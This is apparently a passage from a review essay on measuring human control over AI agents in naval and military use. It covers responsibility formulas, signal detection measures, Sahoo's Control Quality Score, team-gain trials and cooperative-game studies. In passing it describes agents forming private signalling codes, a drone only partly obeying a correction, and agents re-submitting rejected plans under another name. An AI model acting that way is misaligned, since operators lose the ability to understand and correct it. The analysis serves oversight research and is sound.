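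Their reply to the main objection is that a team may comply once by coincidence, but systematic and sustained compliance is generally a sign of normative control, especially when supported by evidence such as the participant's explanations. They also call compliance a weak measure. The reply addresses coincidence, but not the case where a well-programmed agent complies consistently while its supervisor only watches. In that case, the designer has control rather than the supervisor. The participant's explanations would help to distinguish the supervisor's control from the designer's, so they should be part of the measure itself.

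The moral scores were close to zero in every condition, and the researchers accept that this measure failed. They suggest that participants may have had no firm views on whether marriage or gender should count, or that the patient cards were too abstract to engage their feelings. They mainly blame their questions about values, which were a few yes-or-no questions with no concrete cases.

The scoring probably contributed too. Under prior instruction, the moral score was still −0.14, even though the agent put the participant's stated values straight into its formula. If the married nurse in the example had only mild symptoms, her score would be 1.6 and she would go home. The agent would have applied the participant's values as instructed, but the moral measure would record −1 because a patient from favoured groups had received the least care. The measure is based on where the patient went,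 but tracking depends on whether different values would have changed that. The researchers could have tested for tracking by reversing the stated values and rerunning the agent on the same patients.

In the earlier study, van der Waa and colleagues asked experienced health professionals to think aloud as they worked, and also interviewed them. The professionals felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they saw the consequences quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. The loss of felt responsibility is a concern for agents that officers instruct hours in advance, but the study was exploratory and the finding needs a larger test.

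### What five experts would measure

*Variable autonomy* means changing how much a robot decides for itself during a mission. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) starts from other researchers' argument that variable autonomy can secure meaningful human control by satisfying accountability, responsibility and transparency. In preparation for a later experiment with 72 participants, the researchers held one online focus group of about an hour and a half with five experts on meaningful human control: an engineer, a lawyer, a human factors specialist and two computer scientists. The findings are these experts' opinions about what to measure, and other experts might have disagreed with them. The study didn't measure accountability, responsibility or transparency in operators.

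The experts regarded control as a matter of degree and did not think a pass mark made sense. They accepted a team's results only as indirect evidence of control, because a person in full control can make a mistake and a team can do well by chance. Results from many situations would be better evidence than results from one.

They put more weight on whether the operator steps in when the robot wrongly keeps a morally sensitive decision for itself. If the operator takes the decision back, that is a *hit*, and if not, it is a *miss*. Taking back a decision that was not sensitive is a *false alarm*. Then

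hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses), and

true discovery rate = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).

Suppose a robot keeps 20 decisions, five of which are sensitive. An operator who takes back four of those five and six of the others has a hit rate of 80% and a true discovery rate of 40%. Two of the experts considered the hit rate important for control, but not the true discovery rate, because a person is still responsible after an unnecessary intervention. This holds for a single decision, but over a whole watch, an operator who takes back all 20 has a perfect hit rate while no longer using the robot, and will soon have too much to do. Verhagen and colleagues sensibly include both rates in their proposed method.

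The reason for a miss also matters. All five experts thought that misses by an overloaded operator indicate a lack of control, because the system requires more than a person can do. If the operator didn't realise that a decision was sensitive, the experts wanted to know why. The display may have hidden the relevant fact, which is the designer's fault, or the operator may have needed more training, but the hit rate would be the same either way.

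Verhagen and colleagues propose combining several measures in simulated missions. They would pause the simulation, as in Endsley's freeze test, to ask operators about the robot's behaviour as well as the surroundings. They would also record hit rates and check decisions against firefighting guidelines. Afterwards, they would interview operators about their responsibility and the reasons for their misses. These measures are also used to calculate a numerical score for tracing.

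They give tracking much less attention because of a philosophical argument that it can't settle who is responsible. According to the argument, a fact that counts as a reason for one person counts for everyone, so a system that responds to it isn't responding to anyone in particular. On this view, an evaluator needs to measure only tracing. The argument may be right about blame, but an officer also needs to know whether the agent will change its plan when the situation or the orders change. If it won't, the officer would be responsible for something they couldn't control.

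### Telling real control from nominal control

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, and five of them break a limit the captain set. One officer approves everything. Another catches four of the five and approves the rest. Their final decisions comply 95% and 99% of the time, so compliance barely distinguishes the two officers. Their hit rates, the shares of violations they catch, are 0% and 80%. Self-ratings could even rank them in the wrong order, because the officer who checks the proposals knows how hard the job is.

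Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggested for checking reviewers' attention, reveal nominal control better than compliance or questionnaires do. Five planted errors are too few, because catching one more changes the hit rate by 20 percentage points. Evaluators should also count false alarms and ask officers for their reasons, since an officer who caught an error by guessing would pass if they looked only at the numbers.

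A hit rate measures how the operator responds to the agent's mistakes, so tracking needs a separate test. Evaluators can replay a scenario with one relevant change, such as a new order from the captain or a civilian ship in the area, and check that the plan changes accordingly. They can then change something irrelevant, such as the order in which the reports arrive, and check that the plan stays the same. If the agent is built on a language model, they would have to run each version several times, as when testing an agent's stated reasons.

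To test the tracing condition, experimenters can question the designer, the commander and the operator separately about what the agent can't do and who would answer for a mistake. If none of them can both describe the agent's limits and accept responsibility for its mistakes, the condition fails, even if the log is signed.

Military operators' scores on such tests are harder to predict. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that people with medical training might control the agent better than their participants did, and trained officers might likewise notice more. But training can also teach people to defer to the system, as it did with the Patriot crews. Unlike a student playing a doctor, an officer has a history with the system, and may hesitate to overrule software that the navy has approved or be quick to overrule it after a recent accident.

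Simulated stakes affect the tracing condition most, because it requires in part that a person understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible. Participants in the triage experiment earned €15 an hour, and nobody could blame them for a death. A simulation can test whether officers know the agent's limits, but it can only imitate the prospect of answering for a mistake. Evaluators could restore some of that pressure by having officers defend their decisions to their own commander afterwards.

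## Formulas that score human control

Hit rates, replayed scenarios and interviews give evaluators separate results to weigh against one another. A navy could instead use a formula to calculate one number from a ship's records, or even display that number during a mission. Researchers have proposed formulas based on how often the officer's decisions differ from the machine's advice, how well the officer tells good advice from bad, and how closely agents follow the officer.

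### The operator's share of the decision

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures *causal responsibility*, meaning the operator's own contribution to what happens. The measure is based on the idea that if someone could predict everything a ship does from its software's output alone, the officers would be contributing nothing. It uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, to which each possible result with probability *p* adds −*p* × log₂ *p*. A decision that goes either way equally often has an entropy of 1, and one that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0.

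Let *Y* be the machine's output and *Z* the action that the whole system finally takes. Then

operator's responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*).

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action before the machine's output is known, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the full model, *Y* covers everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended. If the operator makes the final decision, the operator's choice *X* can replace *Z*, and the ratio equals [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] ÷ *H*(*X*), where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the joint entropy of *X* and *Y*. Two later papers by the same group misprint this formula, with *H*(*X*) in place of *H*(*Y*).

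Suppose an aid labels half of all tracks hostile and half not hostile, and an officer follows 95% of the labels of each kind. Half the officer's decisions are then "hostile", so *H*(*X*) is 1. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29,

and the officer's responsibility is 0.29. An officer who follows every label scores 0, and one who ignores the labels scores 1.

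The score doesn't depend on whether the officer had a good reason to disagree. An officer who reverses 20% of the labels at random scores 0.72, and one who tosses a coin each time scores 1. The two operators in the earlier example of calibrated trust reversed the same number of labels, so both could score 0.72, although one made far better decisions than the other.

In their original calculations, Douer and Meyer exclude random disagreement by assuming that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has separate evidence about each target. Such an operator contributes less as the machine improves, and the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. Approval and veto get the same score because the model ignores time and the operator receives the same information in both cases.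 Ignoring time is a serious omission for a ship with 30 seconds to decide.

### Testing the share on students and a dairy

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with what people do. Sixty students played factory inspectors who decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed them how a machine had classified the item. The researchers set the difficulty so that half the students could judge about 69% of items correctly without help and the other half about 87%. Each student worked with two machines, one at each of these levels.

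| Students' own ability | Machine's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students of the weaker kind used two accurate machines, one of which raised far more false alarms. The model predicted that they would rely less on that machine, and they did. The measured share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%. Across the six group averages in the two experiments, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98.

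That correlation shows that the two sets of averages rise together, but not that they are close in value. With the accurate, well-matched machine, the weaker students' share of responsibility was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second, when a rational person's would have been 12%. Their higher share went with worse decisions, because they detected defects less well than the machine did alone and would have done better to follow every light.

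Evaluators can therefore partly check for unreasoned disagreement by comparing the measured share with the rational one. If the measured share is much larger, that suggests people are overruling the machine too often. The comparison works only if the evaluators know how good both the person and the machine are.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to an Israeli dairy. An alert signals that a milk tank is empty and needs flushing, and it is correct 99.975% of the time. Obeying a false alert ruins milk worth about 5,000 shekels, while climbing up to check the tank when the alert is true costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even an operator who suspects a false alert should obey it, so the operator's share of responsibility is zero. The researchers also described to employees an operator who had obeyed a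 false alert and spoiled a full tank. A control-room operator thought the colleague bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and three other employees largely agreed with the supervisor.

Douer and colleagues regard the harsher judgments as a bias. Their case is good for the average alert but weaker for this one, because an average share of zero doesn't settle what an operator should have done on one occasion. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was out of the room, so a quick call might have exposed the mistake. The calculation included only two options, obeying the alert or leaving for 15 minutes to inspect the tank.

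### Asking whether an overruling was reasonable

For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, keep the human share and the quality of the choice apart. One measure estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other, *reasonability*, compares the action the person chose with the best one available:

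reasonability = e^(expected value of the chosen action) ÷ e^(expected value of the best action).

In one example, a machine reports a signal, but the operator has strong evidence that there is none. Together, the two sources give an 8% chance that the signal is real. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. Accepting the signal has an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4. Rejecting it has an expected value of −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6. Rejection scores 1 on reasonability and acceptance scores almost 0, even if the signal later proves real. The operator also supplied 79% of the information. An officer who overruled the machine on a whim, against the evidence, would score close to 0 on reasonability.

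In principle, this answers the objection about random disagreement, but the measure is hard to use. Evaluators must know what the officer saw and how much each mistake matters, and logs seldom record either. The score also depends on the units used for payoffs. In another of their examples, the second-best action scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the choice unchanged but lower that score to about 9%.

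More fundamentally, the share measures only the influence the operator has used, whereas control includes influence held in reserve. An officer who checks 100 correct labels and accepts them all scores 0, just like one who never looks. The simple formula also fails when an agent only submits plans for approval. Its output is always "approve this", so knowing it removes no uncertainty, and an officer who rejects one plan in 100 scores the maximum of 1. Evaluators could include the contents of each plan in *Y*, but they would then need many decisions about nearly identical plans, made while neither the agent nor the officer changes. This rules out an agent that learns from its notes.

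### Separating judgment from a habit of approving

Signal detection theory suits approvals better. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how well overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. It requires the share of sound proposals that an officer approves and the share of flawed proposals that the officer approves. The formulas from the transparency experiments turn these rates into sensitivity, *d′*, which is high if the officer distinguishes sound proposals from flawed ones well, and bias, *c*, which is negative if the officer tends to approve.

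Suppose two officers each review 100 proposals, of which testers know that 80 are sound and 20 are flawed.

| | Sound, approved | Sound, rejected | Flawed, approved | Flawed, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 76 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Officer B | 64 | 16 | 6 | 14 |

Officer A approves 95% of the sound proposals and 60% of the flawed ones. The function *z* converts these rates to 1.64 and 0.25, so

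*d′* = 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 and *c* = −½ × (1.64 + 0.25) = −0.95.

Officer B approves 80% and 30%, so

*d′* = 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36 and *c* = −½ × (0.84 − 0.52) = −0.16.

The two officers are about equally good at telling sound plans from flawed ones, but A is much more willing to approve. A has the higher count of correct decisions, 84 to 78, but approves twice as many flawed plans. Better evidence on the screen might raise a low *d′*, while an officer with a strongly negative *c* may need more time for each review or a clearer warning about the harm a flawed plan could do.

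When an officer approves every proposal, *d′* cannot be calculated directly, because *z* is infinite when a rate is 100%. Analysts often avoid this by adding half a case to each cell of the table. With 80 sound and 20 flawed proposals, this correction gives the officer a *d′* of about 0.5, only because the two groups differ in size. Evaluators should check the raw table before treating a positive *d′* as evidence of judgment.

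Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show why a separate figure for bias is useful. They asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy and *d′* did not differ detectably between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without help. The tools without a recommendation produced no detectable shift, though people using them took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

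In this experiment, *c* measures how readily participants found a theme, not how readily they agreed with the AI. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task did not set a different threshold. All participants were members of the public recruited online, so the study can't show how warfare officers would behave.

Officers may also reject good advice rather than approve by habit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled figures give a *d′* of only about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, meaning that people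 were poor at recognising good advice and tended to stick to their own opinion. Berger and colleagues found that a signal detection model with these two factors described their results well, including differences between datasets. The model therefore has better support than the responsibility formula, although the tasks were single judgments rather than the supervision of an agent over several hours.

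The method has limits as a test of control. Testers have to know which proposals are flawed, so it works with planted errors but not in live operations, where nobody knows this yet. Obvious errors will make any officer look perceptive, so a *d′* means little without a description of the errors. The method also measures only the officer's decisions, so if the agent carries out much the same plan under another name after a rejection, *d′* and *c* will not change.

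### Six gauges and their lowest reading

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) addresses that last problem with a Control Quality Score for military agents. The score has six parts, each ranging from 0 to 1, and software would update it throughout a mission.

| Part | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 − the average distance between what operators meant by their instructions and what the agent took them to mean |
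| Correction | The change in behaviour after a correction ÷ the change the operator wanted, divided by a target and capped at 1 |
| Belief | 1 − the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key judgment ÷ the largest gap allowed |
| Action budget | 1 − the irreversible action used so far ÷ the budget the commander set |
| Freshness | 1 − the time since agent and operator last confirmed a shared picture ÷ the longest time allowed |
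| Group coherence | The share of agents that respond correctly and act consistently with their last orders |

For the action budget, every use of a tool has a rating from 0 (reading a database) to 1 (authorising a weapon's release), and the ratings add up as the agent works. The score is the lowest of the six parts:

Control Quality Score = min(interpretation, correction, belief, budget, freshness, coherence).

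Sahoo chose the minimum because control is only as good as its weakest part. An average would let five good readings hide an agent that ignores corrections. Separate software, which the agents can't override, acts on the result. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks more often. From 0.4 to 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and their budgets are frozen. Below 0.4, they may do little more than hold position, and below 0.2, they go to a safe state, such as returning to base.

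Sahoo illustrates the score with a scenario whose events and numbers are invented. Eight drones are watching a river crossing. At minute 23 an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them treat it as real. At minute 28 the commander tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere.

By then the belief part has fallen to 0.58, the correction part to 0.67, the action budget to 0.71 and freshness to 0.80, while interpretation stands at 0.91 and group coherence at 1. The figures at the start of the mission imply that the largest belief gap allowed is 1, so 0.58 corresponds to a gap of 0.42. A drone could be 62% sure the target is real, for example, and the commander only 20% sure. The Control Quality Score equals the lowest part, 0.58, so the software restricts all eight drones to reversible actions.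 An average of the six parts would have been 0.78, which calls only for closer monitoring.

### Where the score goes wrong

The arithmetic appears to use different targets at different times. At the start and at minute 33, the correction part equals the ratio of actual to intended change, which implies a target of 1. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the correction part at minute 28 would have been 0.40 and would have set the score instead of the belief gap. The preset target therefore affects which fault a commander would look for.

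A minimum also can't show that several parts are failing at once. The score at minute 28 would still have been 0.58 if the drone had obeyed the correction and that part had stayed at 0.90, or if all six parts had fallen to 0.58. Sahoo writes that the minimum reflected the compound effect of the two failures, but the calculation doesn't support this. The commander's display shows all six parts, so a person could notice several failing, but the automatic restrictions depend only on the minimum and would be the same in each case.

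The action budget causes a different error. Suppose a commander gives a drone a budget of 5, then personally approves a series of transmissions rated 0.4 each. The drone does as it is told, and the other five parts of the score stay at 0.95. After the sixth transmission it has used 2.4, so the budget part and the overall score are both 0.52. The software freezes the budget and forbids further irreversible actions, though the commander's control is as good as it was at the start. In practice, the drone can therefore use only about 2 of its budget of 5. The display's warning for this part is set at 0.3, which would normally be too late to be useful.

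The same problem appears in the scenario. At minute 33 the budget determines the score, which is 0.71. By minute 45 the score is 0.86, which is possible only if somebody has topped up the budget, but the scenario includes no top-up. A limit on irreversible action is a sensible safeguard, but it measures how much the agent has already committed the commander to, so it would be clearer as a separate gauge, like a fuel gauge.

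The belief part of the score can rise when human control is lost. If the false data had also convinced the commander, the gap between the commander's beliefs and the agent's would have closed, and the score would have risen. An officer with automation bias, who adopts whatever the agent believes, would get a perfect score on this part.

Sahoo acknowledges that the six parts need calibration in experiments and that monitoring them would add to the operator's work. An enemy could also feed in false data to lower the score and stop the drones from working. Some parts depend on quantities that have no standard measure yet, such as the distance between two meanings of an order. The score is a design proposal that has not been tested in a trial.

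### What each approach can detect

| What goes wrong | Operator's share | *d′* and *c* | Control Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer follows every recommendation without checking | Gives 0, but also gives 0 to a careful officer with a flawless agent | Detect it in tests with known errors | Misses it while the agents follow orders |
| The officer overrules the agent at random | Gives a high score | Detect it, with *d′* near 0 | Misses it |
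| The agent does not carry out a correction | Detects it only if evaluators record the final action, not the officer's choice | Miss it | Detects it through the correction part |
| The officer and the agent share a false belief | Can't distinguish it from justified agreement | Detect it in tests with known errors | Misses it, because the gap closes |

For trials with planted errors, *d′* and *c* are the most useful of these numbers, provided that testers also check what the agent does after a rejection. Testers could use the correction part of Sahoo's score on its own for that check. None of the formulas covers tracing, because none measures whether anybody understands the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for it.

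*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) takes a weighted average of how well the state using a weapon can understand it, predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards. With equal weights, a weapon that nobody can override still scores 0.8 if it is perfect in the other four respects. Sahoo's minimum is safer for a fault this serious. The paper sets its pass mark at the lowest score of any system that meets two requirements of the laws of war. Any system below the mark therefore fails at least one requirement, but a system above it may fail one too. The paper also found no published weights that match its five dimensions.

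George, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how much one party's movement reduces the moves available to another. By this measure, an agent that turns and leaves a nearby ship only one safe heading out of ten is more responsible for what follows than an agent that leaves it nine. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups. The measure suits traffic better than planning because someone must be able to list the possible moves.

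*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) offers a way to check such scores, drawn from research on partly automated cars. It starts from the properties a controllable system should have, picks survey questions and measures of behaviour that should correlate if those properties are present, and tests whether they do. It warns that with badly designed automation, such an experiment may measure only how well people cope with the design. Evaluators could test Sahoo's score similarly, by having officers supervise working agents in a simulator. The score should fall when the agents stop obeying corrections and hold steady when they only use up an approved budget.

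## Testing whether people and agents do better together

An officer with full control of an agent can still make its results worse, for example by rejecting its good plans. To find out whether the two should work together, a navy has to know how well each performs alone.

### Team gain

Suppose a warfare officer working alone finds an acceptable plan in 70% of simulated scenarios, and an agent working alone finds one in 85%. Working together, they succeed in 80%. The agent has raised the officer's success rate by 10 percentage points, but the officer has lowered the agent's by 5. *Team gain* is the amount by which a human–agent team outperforms the better of the human alone and the agent alone:

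team gain = team's score − the higher of the two solo scores.

Here it is 80 − 85 = −5 points. A trial without the agent's solo runs would have shown only the 10-point improvement.

The team's gain depends mostly on what happens when the officer and the agent disagree. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 59.5% of scenarios (0.70 × 0.85) and both are wrong in 4.5%. In the other 36%, only one of them is right. The agent is right in 71% of these disagreements, so an officer who always deferred to the agent would do as well as the agent alone. A team score of 80% means that the officer ended up with the right plan in only 57% of the disagreements. The team would outperform the agent alone only if that figure were above 71%.

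Keeping a person involved can be justified even when the team gain is negative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept that comparing a team with the person alone can be enough where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Armed forces are often in that position. They still need the agent's solo score, because it shows how much performance they give up by involving a person in this particular way. They also need a separate count of the worst mistakes, because losing 5 points may be worthwhile if the officer stops a plan that would have hit an airliner.

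### Designing the trial

Testing the agent alone is relatively easy because, in a simulator, the software can carry out the agent's first choice without human approval. Testers should run each scenario several times, since the agent's plans may vary.

To compare crews with and without the agent, testers need two equally difficult sets of scenarios, A and B, because crews would remember a scenario they had already met. Testers can divide trained crews into four groups.

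| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew alone, set A | Crew with agent, set B |
| 2 | Crew with agent, set A | Crew alone, set B |
| 3 | Crew alone, set B | Crew with agent, set A |
| 4 | Crew with agent, set B | Crew alone, set A |

The order has to vary because people improve with practice, which the Dutch triage experiment did not fully allow for.

The unaided crews should have their normal equipment, and the same time and information as the others. Crews know that equipment better than they know the agent, so the Intelligent Ship evaluations left out this comparison. A better solution is to train crews with the agent until their results stop improving, and only then start scoring. Before the trial, the testers should agree what counts as an acceptable plan and how late it may arrive. If a late plan counts as a failure, a single score covers both speed and quality.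 The judges shouldn't know whether a plan came from a person, an agent or both.

Scenarios in which testers plant errors in the agent's output need a separate score. Suppose testers plant errors in the agent's plan in one scenario out of five, and the agent's solo score falls from 85% to 68%. If the team still succeeds in 80% of the other scenarios, and in half of those with planted errors, its score is 74%. This beats both the officer's 70% and the agent's 68%, so the planted errors alone have changed the team gain from −5 points to +4.

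Small trials, such as the final Intelligent Ship evaluation with its five runs, can't reliably detect small gains. With 100 scenarios in each condition, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 80% and 85% is about 5.4 points, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. Testers would need about 900 independent scenarios per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if they used the same scenarios in every condition. They would need more if a few crews supplied all the runs, because one crew's runs resemble each other.

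### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, they converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviations. They have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe AI agents that search for new experiments, read them and update the averages.

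| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the comparison with the better of the two | 106 | 54 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The margins of error around the two averages, −0.23 and −0.35, overlap, so the figures don't show that teams have become worse.

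These averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

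They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The calculation used above for the officer and the agent fits this. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, they reached the right answer in about 86% of their disagreements with it over birds, but only 60% over hotel reviews, where always following the AI would have been right 69% of the time. This is discouraging for a navy whose agents keep improving, because more of its tasks will come to resemble the hotel reviews.

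How people and AI share the work may matter as much as their abilities. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, and their results were inconclusive. The 2026 analysis includes more of these experiments, and combinations of people and AI did better when they divided some of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments differed from the rest in other ways.

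The Dutch triage experiment suggests the same, since compliance was highest when participants and the agent divided the patients between them. It can't establish that people and agents do better together, though, because the agent never worked alone. Even when it decided about every patient, it used the participant's stated values.

The 2026 analysis has weaknesses too. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most research on generative AI still can't measure team gain. Leaving out eight outlying experiments changes the average from −0.35 to −0.20. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models far behind the best ones of late 2026. Better models would raise the team's score but make a team gain harder to achieve, because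 they would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

### Agents that have practised only with themselves

An agent can excel at a cooperative task and still be a poor partner. Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works very well for competitive games such as chess, but in a cooperative game the copies may develop a private code, because any signal that both can interpret improves their performance.

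Researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Tokens are limited, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. Some agents, for instance, have learned to use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". A copy of the same agent understands this immediately, but a human partner has no reason to interpret the hint that way.

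Agents that train together can do badly when paired with agents from separate training runs. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), combinations of different learning agents scored only slightly above zero. Another agent from the same year averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 with agents that had learned separately by the same method. The same could happen in a control room. If two drones train together, one may learn to turn left to signal that it has found something. The other will come to help, but an operator will see only a drone leaving its search area.

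A training method called Other-Play, published in 2020, discourages such codes. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the method in effect shuffles them between the two partners during training, and a code that depends on the colour red no longer works. Other-Play agents averaged 22.5 points with separately trained agents. In a small earlier test with people, they averaged 15.8.

### Equal scores and unequal preferences

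In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people would do better with an Other-Play agent than with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied which agent came first. Scores rose between the first set of games and the second, so a fixed order would have favoured the agent played second.

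The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular. They found no detectable difference in the scores, but with only 29 participants and widely varying results, they can't conclude that the agents were equally good. Participants clearly preferred playing with SmartBot, and they trusted it more, understood it better and considered it more reliable. Those who rated themselves as experienced players disliked Other-Play much more than the novices did.

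Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, its highest score in the study, but all three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

A designer who looked only at the workload answers could mistake an agent that people had given up on for a success. Participants were split over which agent demanded more mental effort, but their comments indicated that Other-Play was often easy to work with because they had given up on it. After the agent ignored several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

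Preferences matter because operators can refuse to use an agent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would put him in danger. But the player who did twice as well with Other-Play would have scored only half as many points with the agent he or she liked. A trial therefore has to measure both performance and preference, and an agent that does well on only one needs more work.

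The same laboratory later looked for qualities that predict which agents people like. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with a selection of eight agents. The joint score of a person and an agent only weakly predicted the person's preference. The variety of the agent's actions was a better predictor, as was how rarely it made moves that look irrational, such as discarding a card known to be playable. The researchers hope developers can reward such qualities during training, when asking people for their opinion after every game is impractical.

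### Training for unfamiliar partners

Most newer methods train an agent with a wider range of partners before it works with a person. Researchers usually test these methods in versions of Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to stay out of each other's way.

During training, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns to recognise different styles of play. When it meets a new partner, it estimates which style the partner is using and adjusts its own. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes agents that train with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agents outperformed earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar agents and with simulated people. The researchers also tested them with real people in two kitchens.

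*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that, in tests with 40 people, training with varied, imperfect partners helped an agent work more smoothly with participants and get in their way less often. Agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents, and the researchers attributed this to participants' differing experience of the game. Each round lasted only 60 seconds, so the experiment didn't test whether a person and an agent would still coordinate well after four hours on watch.

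A different approach is to have the strongest language models write the agents' programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that could play it with unfamiliar partners. The models could not see programs from other runs, so each had to test its program against copies of that program or against partners it wrote. Even so, programs from separate runs worked well together and set new records in Overcooked and another cooperative game. In earlier research, programs by older models had failed even at simple coordination.

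The researchers also used Hanabi to test whether a model could learn human habits from a text. Many Hanabi players follow a published set of conventions about what hints mean. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points with a bot that follows these conventions when the model did not have the text, and 20.25 when it did, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Warship crews also have written procedures and standard phrases, and giving these to an agent would be easy to try before any special training. But Chirra and colleagues tested their programs only in simulation, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

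### What simulated people can replace

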